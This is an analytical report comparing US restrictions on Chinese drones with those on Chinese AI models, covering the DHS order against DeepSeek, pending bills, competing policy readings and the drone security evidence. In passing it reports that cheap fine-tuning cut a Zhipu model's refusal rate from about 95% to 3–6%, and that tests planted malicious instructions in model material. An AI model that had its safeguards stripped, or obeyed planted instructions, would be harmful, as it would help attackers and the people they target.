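The Entity List restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it, although ChinaTechNews describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and American companies still run its GLM models. A listing could still hurt a laboratory by making it harder to get American chips and cloud services, and it might deter cautious customers.

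The hosting proposal would probably have changed more for ordinary users. Many American companies reach Chinese models through a domestic cloud provider, and a provider facing open-ended liability for a free model might stop offering it. That could remove Chinese models from much of the market without an announced ban.

None of these ideas became policy at the time, because officials who worried about innovation opposed more regulation. Commerce has used its supply-chain powers to prepare rules against both Chinese AI and Chinese drones, but has issued neither. It withdrew the drone rule in January. By July several of the opponents of regulation had left the administration, and the remaining officials favoured discouraging Chinese AI through procurement rules, the threat of listing and publicity about security flaws. One source told Axios that this would be "slower and more durable" than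 a ban.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, saw the same discussions as an attempt by the leading closed laboratories to have the government remove their open-source competition. Axios's sources gave this some support, saying that large AI companies or their allies had brought proposals against open models every few months. Sacks has long taken a side in that fight, and companies with a commercial motive can still be right about a security risk. But the dispute helps explain why the administration agreed on the threat but not on a rule.

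### The order against DeepSeek

On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed the broadest American restriction on a foreign AI developer so far. It did not file the order for publication until October 19, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026).

The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove the products they already have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Both requirements also cover other companies' products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts the agencies' national-security systems. An agency could ask CISA for an exception within 60 days if it had a compelling reason, such as a mission that depended on the software. If the 60 days ran from the date on the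 order, they ended on September 22, four weeks before software suppliers could read the order publicly.

DHS relied on an existing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to review risky suppliers and recommend their exclusion. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS can then act on a recommendation for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The government first used the power in September 2025, against the Swiss software firm Acronis. A standard clause in federal contracts generally extends such orders to contractors, who may not supply or use an excluded product in their government work.

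Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's hosted service. Its servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to company infrastructure, and employees' prompts could become intelligence. These reasons do not apply when an American agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. For that case, DHS said the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws. The restriction is broader than its main argument supports, much as the FCC's drone listing covered Norwegian aircraft on grounds that mostly applied to Chinese ones. A practical defence in both cases is that agencies can more easily follow a rule based on the supplier than one based on where the software runs.

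The phrase about DeepSeek implementations could cause disputes. It clearly covers a help-desk tool that sends questions to a DeepSeek model, but less clearly covers an American model whose training data included a small share of DeepSeek outputs. Drone makers had a similar problem from 2019, when Congress barred the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese parts, though they could at least open the aircraft to check for those parts.

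China objected at once. Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding a consensus between the two presidents and promised "all necessary measures" against substantive harm. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, according to the Associated Press report *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (ABC News, 2026). A forthcoming summit may have helped stop Commerce's drone rule in January, but DHS published this order despite the planned Shenzhen meeting.

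### Warnings, disclosure and pending bills

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that, according to the NSA's announcement, concerns Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It was not the warning to businesses that officials had discussed. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the six accused firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The advisory puts no legal duty on companies already using these firms' models. At the same time, Congress was advancing the bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That bill would not forbid anything either.

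American developers have also restricted access to their models on their own initiative. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the measures that Anthropic announced in October, which include limits on suspicious accounts and charges for some malicious requests. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but also lost it some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. Sacks has suggested that such defences make government action less urgent. They protect American models from copying but do not affect Chinese models that companies have already downloaded.

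In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder plan for private users, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which relays the report, describes the proposal as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions likely to anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb responded that it relied overwhelmingly on American models.

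A disclosure rule might embarrass the government too. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. The DeepSeek order does not cover Alibaba, so it did not require anyone to remove the model.

Two proposals would close that gap for government use. The first is Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the defence act for 2027, which Zhou summarises. The 2026 act named DeepSeek and its parent, but Section 1651 would bar the Pentagon from buying, deploying or using listed models from ten developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It also covers derivative models, which draw substantially on a restricted model's weights, parameters or training outputs. Renaming a Chinese model, compressing it or merging it with another would not exempt it.

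Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the second proposal, the China FIREWALL Act, on October 1. It would require agencies across the federal government to remove AI models from what it calls foreign entities of concern, along with software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American software company that built its product on Qwen could lose its federal customers. Zhou expects rules like these to make suppliers wary even before they apply.

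The drone record suggests that Section 1651 has the better chance, because stand-alone drone bills stalled until legislators attached them to the defence act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had not settled the final text by December 5, so the section was still a proposal.

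### What remains legal

The United States has no market-wide ban on Chinese AI models. A private company may download the weights, alter them, host them for others and build products on them, and no federal rule requires it to tell its customers. As late as November, Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is accurate for the commercial market, but the DeepSeek order had by then cut that company off from federal buyers.

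As of early December 2026, no Western government was known to have made it illegal for private companies to run a Chinese model's published weights or for cloud providers to host them. Italy's order, the strictest Western measure against private use, covers only DeepSeek's service.

Earlier in 2026, the FCC barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, ABC News reports. It could use the same method as for drones because robots also contain radios.

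With no ban in place, private use keeps growing. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to watch prices, so they probably favor cheap models more than large companies do.

### Restrictions on American models

China has the oldest and widest restrictions on American AI models. Its internet filters block ChatGPT. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security review and register its model before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Chinese developers have registered hundreds of models, but no American model is known to have been registered.

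The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so a Chinese company may run an American open-weight model internally, and many have built on Meta's Llama. China therefore restricts foreign AI services but largely leaves downloadable models alone, as Italy does with DeepSeek. American companies have also imposed their own restrictions on Chinese users. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in July 2026, which was a company decision rather than a state order.

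Other governments' restrictions on American models have mostly been brief and have had little to do with the models' origin. Italy's Garante blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023 over its handling of personal data, and let it return four weeks later after OpenAI made changes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women. Both restored access within weeks. India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers because either could leak confidential documents.

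China may cut off foreign users before the United States does. Its commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for about a month in mid-2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. In October the government proposed export restrictions on certain advanced models. China had already put export controls on some drones and drone parts in 2023. The proposed rules could stop later releases from reaching American companies, but nobody can recall weights that people around the world have already copied.

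### The two records side by side

US restrictions on AI have moved much faster than those on drones did. More than six years passed between the Army's first ban and the law that stopped every federal agency from buying Chinese drones. The same progression took 18 months for DeepSeek. Much of the difference arose because Congress had to pass a law before civilian agencies as a whole stopped buying Chinese drones, while DHS could use a 2018 law against DeepSeek. By 2025, officials were also more willing to treat Chinese technology as a risk.

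The DeepSeek order is narrower than the drone law, which covers every company based in China. The order covers only DeepSeek and products built with its technology, so a civilian agency that replaced DeepSeek with Qwen, another Chinese model, would comply.

The table counts time from the Army's ban in August 2017 for the drone steps and from the Navy's ban in January 2025 for the AI steps. It leaves out privacy orders and the disclosure plan, which have no close equivalent in the American drone record.

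| Stage | Drones | Time since first ban | AI models | Time since first ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military service bars use | Army, August 2017 | Start | Navy, January 2025 | Start |
| Pentagon suspends all off-the-shelf products, whatever their origin | May 2018 | 9 months | **No counterpart** | |
| A civilian agency stops use | Interior, October 2019 | 2 years 2 months | NASA, January 2025 | About a week |
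| Law bars Pentagon use | December 2019 | 2 years 4 months | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 11 months |
| Commerce puts a leading maker on the Entity List | DJI, December 2020 | 3 years 4 months | Zhipu, January 2025 | Shortly before the first ban |
| Pentagon names a maker as a Chinese military company | DJI, October 2022 | 5 years 2 months | Partial: Tencent, January 2025 | Shortly before the first ban |
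| A state's ban on public bodies takes effect | Florida, January 2023 | 5 years 5 months | Texas, January 2025 | About a week |
| Civilian agencies must stop buying | December 2023 | 6 years 4 months | DeepSeek only, July 2026 | 18 months |
| Commerce prepares a supply-chain rule, then drops it | January 2025 to January 2026 | 7 years 5 months | Draft shelved before July 2026 | Under 18 months |
| Civilian agencies must stop using existing products | December 2025 | 8 years 4 months | DeepSeek only, July 2026 | 18 months |
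| Federal grant money may not pay for the product | December 2025 | 8 years 4 months | **No counterpart** | |
| No new foreign models for any buyer | December 2025 | 8 years 4 months | **No counterpart** | |
| Some products already on sale must leave the market | Proposed July 2026 | 8 years 11 months | **No counterpart** | |

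## Four readings of the drone precedent

People disagree about what the drone restrictions imply for AI. Some think Washington moved too slowly against DJI and should move faster on AI. Others think it protected American manufacturers in the name of security and will do the same for AI laboratories. Some consider drones a poor guide to AI because nobody can stop a published file at the border. Others, including some officials, would limit where people use Chinese models but leave them on the market.

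These views overlap. The House chairmen, for example, argue for speed but mostly recommend limits on use.

### Act sooner

The joint House report of November 20, 2026 makes the fullest case for acting early. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar start in 2012, when the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. According to the account the House Committee on Homeland Security published, DJI followed a similar course. Its drones spread to police departments, farms, builders and the operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines. By the time the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025, whole industries relied on them.

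The chairmen think the stakes are higher with AI, partly because models are harder to trace and remove than equipment. They also think China is deliberately fostering dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. State investors and subsidised computing help Chinese laboratories sustain heavy losses, so American developers struggle to match their prices. The chairmen believe licence terms are already changing, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

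Another part of their argument has no close parallel in the drone debate. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It rated the model on a par with Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen also report that about $4,400 of work cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. They cite an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

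Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives another reason not to leave the decision to buyers. He told The Record that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front. He also said China is using state policy and capital to kill competition (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The case for acting sooner depends on three factual claims: that the early warnings were correct, that users find it hard to give up a product once they rely on it, and that an early restriction costs less than a late one. The Huawei example supports the second claim better than the other two. The $5 billion was the cost of removing the equipment, not of any damage it did. An earlier ban would have left less to remove, but rural carriers would have paid more for their networks in the meantime. Drones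 fit the pattern less well because the government has never ordered private owners to give up their DJI aircraft, so it has had no comparable removal bill.

The cyberattack argument also supports a different policy from restricting which models American companies use, because attackers can download Zhipu's model either way. Barring Airbnb from using Chinese models would not have protected a bank in Seoul, but better defences and shared intelligence, which the chairmen also recommend, might have.

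### What the twelve recommendations would do

The chairmen group their twelve recommendations under five headings. They want to build an American alternative, know which models are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe these measures:

- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
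- a standard for recording a model's provenance
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components inside a product
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models
- a bar on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process
- a bar on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure

According to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the chairmen also asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. The chairmen think government use would give private buyers more confidence in the technology.

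None of these measures is a market-wide ban. The infrastructure rule comes closest, because it would bind private companies such as electricity utilities. But it covers only high-risk functions, so a utility could presumably still use a Chinese model to answer questions about bills.

The heading on illicit extraction could also cover broader measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found them guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, according to Reuters. Sanctions can forbid Americans to do any business with a company, but it is less clear how they would apply to a model file the company has already given away.

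In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit all AI developed in China, but the chairmen did not take up that idea. Their recommendations resemble the drone rules that applied to government before December 2025, with additions on disclosure and infrastructure. If Congress had adopted the same recommendations for drones, most private pilots could still buy a new DJI drone. The chairmen's complaint about a late response therefore seems to concern government use, infrastructure and the lack of an American competitor more than private sales.

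Politics may also have shaped the list. The chairmen published it hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, where he had spoken warmly about China in his meetings with Xi. Demanding an outright ban on Chinese models would have put them more openly at odds with the president of their own party.

### Protection in the name of security

Critics of the drone rules argue that American officials find a security threat when a Chinese product starts to win. Selina Xu, a technology writer, made this argument about AI in *From TikTok to DeepSeek* (2025), within days of DeepSeek's rise to the top of the app charts. Xu says that policymakers favour open access while American companies lead and cite national security when a rival emerges. Xu accepts that DeepSeek's censorship and its storage of data in China may be real problems, but thinks a ban on one popular app would lead to bans on any Chinese app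 that Americans liked.

Karl Bode applies the argument to drones in harsher terms in *The Trump FCC’s Chinese Drone Ban* (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt. He contends that the administration has never offered hard evidence against DJI and that the ban mainly protects less popular American companies from competition. He also points to drone investments by Trump's sons. Those investments give the family an interest in the outcome, but they cannot explain the whole ban, since Congress set the deadline for DJI and Autel in a law that President Biden signed. They could explain more of the administration's later decision to bar every other foreign maker.

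In *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban' Will Soon Be Mirrored* (Techdirt, 2026), Bode predicts that AI will be treated as TikTok was. According to Bode, politicians spent four years warning about TikTok and then "fixed" the problem by passing the app to wealthy allies of the president.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more measured case in 2025, arguing that a ban would deprive American developers of competition and ideas. It did not discuss drones or accuse anyone of bad faith. It credited pressure from DeepSeek for Google's Gemma 3, which roughly matched DeepSeek's performance with 3% of the processing power. It also cited an experiment in which DeepSeek used its own model to train a version of Meta's Llama and greatly improved it. Cato generally opposes trade restrictions, so its conclusion was predictable, but it has no product to sell in this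 dispute.

When the FCC acted in December 2025, DJI said that concerns about its data security were not based on evidence and amounted to protectionism. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Its requests for a security audit, which Bode says lawmakers ignored for years, are better evidence for its claim, because a company that knew it would fail would have less reason to ask. Still, asking carries little risk if the company expects no one to grant the request.

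Chinese state media make a similar argument about AI. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, quotes the analyst Ma Jihua, who attributes the push to American fears of losing a technological monopoly. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) calls the House inquiry politically driven and warns that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. These statements come from a state newspaper whose government blocks ChatGPT, and they are weak evidence of Washington's motives. The warning about costs is more credible because the House chairmen also think American companies chose Chinese models for their low prices.

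Commercial interests also support restriction. OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese developers, proposed a ban on some of their models in 2025.

The protectionist reading depends on officials having little evidence of risk, American firms gaining from the rules, and restrictions following competitive success more closely than danger. The exemptions for drones made in America support this reading, because moving a factory to the United States doesn't by itself make a drone's software safer.

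Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, provided a partial test of the critics' view. Within hours, the model led a ranking of AI systems at building web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Three days later, Axios reported that officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models had revived their efforts. The timing is what critics would expect. But by late November, Washington had not restricted private use, so competitive fear had started a debate without producing a ban.

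### A file is not a drone

Others doubt that the drone record is much of a guide to AI bans, because the drone rules relied on physical goods passing through a few places where officials could stop them. A new drone needs an FCC approval, an importer and usually a shop, while published model weights need none of these. Khawam starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether any government could carry one out.

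The security case also changes. The main worry about DJI is that data would reach the manufacturer, and this does not apply when a company runs a model's weights itself. Moolenaar replies that some risks remain even then, and the tests that planted malicious instructions in a model's material support his claim. But those risks come from the model's behaviour, not from a connection to China.

The law may also treat AI models differently from drones. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. If the courts decided that weights are speech, the government would need a stronger justification for a ban than the FCC had to give for drones.

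This reading depends on users being able and willing to run models without help from a company that obeys the law, and the newest Chinese models make that harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold. Most businesses would have to rent access from a cloud provider, which a government can regulate. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Smaller models would be much harder to control.

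Downloaded copies also become outdated. The FCC blocked new DJI drone models but let existing ones keep flying, and a rule against hosting future Chinese AI releases could similarly leave users with models that gradually fall behind. If AI models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, that might take months, whereas a drone can remain useful for years.

The difference between AI model files and drones matters more for whether a ban would work than for whether governments will attempt one. State governors banned DeepSeek from official devices without first settling how to control its weights.

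### Restrict the use and leave the market open

Many officials favour measures that discourage Chinese AI without forbidding it. One such measure is the disclosure plan that the Treasury and the White House science office discussed, which also fits the administration's general opposition to AI regulation. Moolenaar welcomed the plan as an important step, so he is again closer to these officials than his warnings about DJI might suggest.

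Congress has considered a similar approach since 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the China committee, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless the agencies first got approval, but it would not affect private buyers.

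Cato also belongs here when it turns from criticism to policy. It accepts that highly sensitive federal data should be kept away from Chinese AI, but otherwise recommends informed choice, with app stores removing unsafe software. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would base the rule on the results of mandatory safety tests for every model, whichever country it came from. Unlike a rule based on nationality, this would also catch a dangerous American model, but it would require an administration that dislikes AI regulation to regulate American companies.

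The drone record gives this approach some support, although its advocates rarely mention it. For eight years, federal rules applied mainly to the government and recipients of federal money, while farmers and builders could still buy foreign drones. When the FCC restricted the whole market, officials had to exempt a long list of products within 17 days. Someone who wants to protect sensitive users at a modest cost could reasonably stop short of market-wide restrictions.

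The first of the three main factual claims behind it is that the danger of Chinese AI depends on how it is used. Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen entirely on its own systems, which seems much safer than typing client secrets into DeepSeek's app. Readers could not tell these uses apart from a public notice saying only that a company uses Chinese AI.

The second claim is that procurement rules and embarrassment change what private companies do. Airbnb responded to the disclosure proposal by stressing its use of American models, which suggests that it cares about the label, but not that it would change its models because of it.

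The third reading is that governments can stop at limits on use, but the drone record is discouraging. Each American restriction on drones gave officials a list, a finding or a precedent that they later used for a wider restriction. An AI provenance standard could be used the same way, since a government that knows where Chinese models are can ban them more easily.

### What each reading predicts by the end of 2028

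Techdirt made explicit forecasts, as did the source who told Axios that the emerging policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban. The other predictions in the table follow from the arguments for each reading.

| Reading | Prediction for the next two years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act sooner | Without early limits, Chinese models spread into more products, their makers raise prices or withhold new versions, and removal becomes expensive | Companies switch models quickly and cheaply when the terms change |
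| Protection in the name of security | Restrictions reach private buyers as Chinese models catch up, with little published evidence and favourable treatment for American developers | Officials publish test results and hold American models to the same standard |
| A file is not a drone | If Washington bans Chinese models for everyone, many users keep running copies or derivative models | Use falls sharply once American cloud providers withdraw the models |
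| Restrict the use | Agencies and contractors give up Chinese models, some companies have to disclose them, and other private use stays legal | Congress or the Commerce Department forbids private companies to use them |

The predictions in the first and last rows can both come true, because limits on government use would not stop Chinese models from spreading through private business. The prediction about files can't be tested unless someone imposes a ban.

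If AI restrictions follow the drone timetable, a market-wide rule would come around mid-2028, two years after the July 2026 order against DeepSeek. That is how long passed between the law against federal purchases of Chinese drones and the FCC's bar on new foreign models. A rule could come sooner, since AI restrictions reached the stage of federal orders and purchase bans about four times as fast as drone restrictions did. A scandal could also speed it up, and reports about the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy have already increased pressure on the administration to be tougher. But no law sets a deadline for action on Chinese AI like the one Congress set for DJI.

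### Where they disagree

**Proof of risk.** The House chairmen rely partly on classified briefings and put some material in a classified annex. Their critics think the government has not earned the trust this requires. Those who emphasise offline use want evidence about the model file, since evidence about DeepSeek's servers does not apply to it. Supporters of limits on use can accept weaker proof, because a mistaken rule for a defence ministry does much less harm than one for the whole economy.

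**Reach.** The chairmen want a standard that would identify a Chinese model inside another company's product. Critics of the file comparison doubt that any rule could track a model that far. How much that limit would matter depends on the rule's purpose. An agency can protect its data by controlling its suppliers, but a government that wants to end national dependence on Chinese models has to find most of the copies.

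**Cost.** People who want early action focus on the expense of removing a product after it has spread, while people who oppose bans focus on the expense of doing without it. For a free AI model, both are mostly engineers' time and any loss of performance.

**Industrial results.** The chairmen think the United States must build its own cheap open-weight models with federal help. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China asks whether American strategy spares companies from choosing between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. Cato expects foreign competition to produce better American models than protection would. Bode thinks protection mainly helps firms that could not otherwise win customers. The sales, prices and products of American drone makers since 2017 offer some evidence, though military orders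 complicate the comparison.

**Security practice.** Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Cato argues that different models find different flaws, so American security teams barred from using Chinese ones would miss weaknesses that attackers could see. Both may be right, because a model can write insecure code and still be good at finding flaws in other people's code. A company could use such a model to check its software for vulnerabilities without letting it write the code, but a market-wide ban would prevent this.

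## Whether the stated security risks were shown

American officials have given four main reasons for restricting Chinese drones: the drones could send data to China, people in China could disable them or take them over through their software, China could cut off the supply in a war, and DJI's business could help China's military. Laboratory tests can check the first reason and part of the second. The other two depend on Chinese policy and on who supplies whom, so inspecting a drone can't settle them.

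### The government's published case against foreign drones

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes the full text of the interagency body's December 2025 finding. The body's officials wrote that foreign-made drones and parts "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations". They reported no test of any drone and no case in which a manufacturer had stolen data or disabled an aircraft.

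The officials' summary of evidence cites security planning for the World Cup and the Olympics, news reports about cheap drones in Ukraine and Gaza, and an article about drug cartels. This material shows that people use drones as weapons, but a cartel needs no help from the manufacturer to do that and could use an American drone instead. The argument about foreign law is more relevant. The officials wrote that some governments can force a company to hand over live images and locations, or to change a drone's behaviour through a remote update, which is a reasonable worry about China.

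The officials based their cybersecurity claims on guidance that CISA and the FBI issued in January 2024. According to the news site California Insider, the guidance warns that drones can gather intelligence on critical infrastructure, that software updates may add data collection without the user's knowledge, and that a drone connected to a network may expose other information there. The warning about updates fits what the security firm GRIMM found in DJI's Android app. But the agencies were describing what the products made possible, and their warnings are not evidence that DJI did any of these things.

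Officials say classified files contain more evidence. In June 2024, two Republican committee chairs, Mark Green and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked CISA and the Energy Department to publish findings on Chinese drones (DroneLife, 2024). Their letter, *Request to Declassify Information on National Security Risks of Chinese-Made Drones* (2024), concerned an analysis by Sandia National Laboratories. The chairs understood that publishing it would not expose sensitive intelligence sources or methods. The analysis probably does describe a problem, because legislators who wanted tighter rules would be unlikely to request the release of findings that cleared DJI. But the government is not known to have released it, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is.

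The Pentagon also cited classified evidence in an April 2026 memo urging the FCC to reject DJI's request to come off the Covered List. Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department Urges FCC to Oppose DJI Petition Over Security Risks* (2026) first reported the memo. According to DroneXL, the Pentagon said the finding drew on both classified and unclassified intelligence, and mentioned a classified annex sent to Congress on April 3. McNabb's *Pentagon Filing Opposes DJI Petition, Citing National Security Risks and Classified Information* (2026) describes the annex as additional supporting evidence. Congress received it more than three months after the listing, so it is unclear how much of it officials had considered in December.

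### What testers found in DJI's products

Several teams have published tests of DJI products. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory tested two drones in 2019, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested three in 2020. GRIMM examined DJI's Android app that year to check earlier findings by the French security firm Synacktiv. Nico Schiller and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Germany published *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* in 2023. The most recent tests are by OnDefend, an American security firm.

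| Tester | What they examined | Who paid | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2019 | Two drones with DJI's restricted Government Edition software | Department of Homeland Security | No major concerns about data leaks |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, 2020 | Three models for government and business users | PrecisionHawk, a drone-services company | No evidence of data going to DJI or China |
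| GRIMM, 2020 | DJI's GO 4 app for Android | An unnamed seller of defence and public-safety technology | The app could install updates from outside Google's store and had collected phone identifiers |
| Schiller and colleagues, 2023 | Four camera drones | University research | 16 security flaws, most of them exploitable through the pilot's phone |
| OnDefend, 2026 | The Air 3S and the Matrice 4E | DJI | No hidden back doors and no data leaving the United States |

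OnDefend tested DJI's drones from October 2025 to March 2026. McNabb (2026) reports in *DJI Releases Independent Security Assessment as FCC Covered List Debate Continues* that the testers bought the consumer drones from shops without telling DJI and took the business models from dealers' stock. They examined hardware, firmware, software and radio signals, and rated none of the flaws they found above low risk. The ten low-risk findings included weak encryption settings in the app and login tokens placed in web addresses, according to Digital Camera World.

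DJI commissioned the audit, according to its statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026), and worked with OnDefend on repairs during the tests. That is a reason for caution, but the drones were bought at retail, so DJI could not easily have supplied specially prepared ones. The FCC (2026) invited public comment on the report until August 28.

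The findings on DJI are fairly easy to reconcile because the researchers tested different things. Booz Allen and OnDefend tracked where data went and saw none going to China. Schiller's team looked for ways to attack the drones and found flaws that let them crash one in flight. They also showed that DJI's drones broadcast their position signal unencrypted, so a stranger with modest radio equipment could locate the pilot. DJI repaired the flaws before the paper came out. A hostile government could have exploited them, but so could any capable hacker, and the researchers did not suggest that DJI had planted them.

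GRIMM's result is the most awkward for DJI, because a maker that can push software directly to a phone can change what its app does after an audit ends. OnDefend's clean result covers two models over five months. In a statement DJI published, OnDefend recommended continued testing of firmware and updates, and checks on chip integrity.

A good test result also did little to change government policy. In 2021 a Pentagon report that recommended two DJI Government Edition models for official use became public. The department said the release was unauthorised and that DJI's products still posed a potential threat.

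### Dependence in wartime

McNabb observes that officials have increasingly justified the restrictions by citing concerns about the supply of parts. Travis Metz, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, argues that an adversary would not sell the United States parts for millions of drones during a war, a claim that cannot be tested by auditing a DJI drone.

Public evidence is stronger for the risk of depending on Chinese suppliers than for data theft. In October 2024 China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which cut it off from its battery supplier and forced it to ration batteries to customers. This is a good reason to build a supply of parts outside China. It is a weaker reason to stop a wedding photographer from buying a finished DJI drone, unless the sale goes to an American maker instead and helps it grow.

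### The assessment Congress asked for

Section 1709 gave an agency a year to judge DJI's equipment. DJI read this as a call to inspect its products and volunteered for an inspection. According to DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the company's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, wrote to five leading officials, including Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, on March 3, 2025, and never received a reply. DJI was still asking for a review in December, as McNabb (2025) reported in *DJI Urges Federal Agencies to Initiate NDAA-Mandated Security Review*.

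DJI says no agency, as far as it knows, specifically investigated its products. It also points out that the December finding does not name the company or analyse any of its drones. The FCC considers the legal requirement met because several national-security agencies agreed with the interagency body's conclusion. The Pentagon says the review it took part in did cover DJI technologies.

Both accounts could be true if officials reviewed intelligence about DJI without testing its drones. The law required a determination, and the wording DJI quotes from it does not mention a laboratory. Still, the public has no technical assessment from the year Congress set aside for one.

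DroneXL reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended Autel's listing by citing controversies about DJI, including the behaviour of its apps and the data it allegedly collected. Autel replied that evidence against one company cannot automatically justify restricting another. This objection is stronger for the hundreds of other foreign manufacturers that the FCC covered on the same day.

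### DJI's case against the Pentagon list

DJI has also challenged its place on the list of Chinese military companies. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the designation in September 2025, although he rejected most of the Pentagon's specific factual claims, according to DroneXL.

On August 14, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent part of the case back to the district judge. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, reports that the appeals judges rejected three of DJI's four arguments. They found that DJI had received due process, that substantial evidence showed it received certain help from the Chinese government, and that the Pentagon had not treated it unfairly compared with similar companies.

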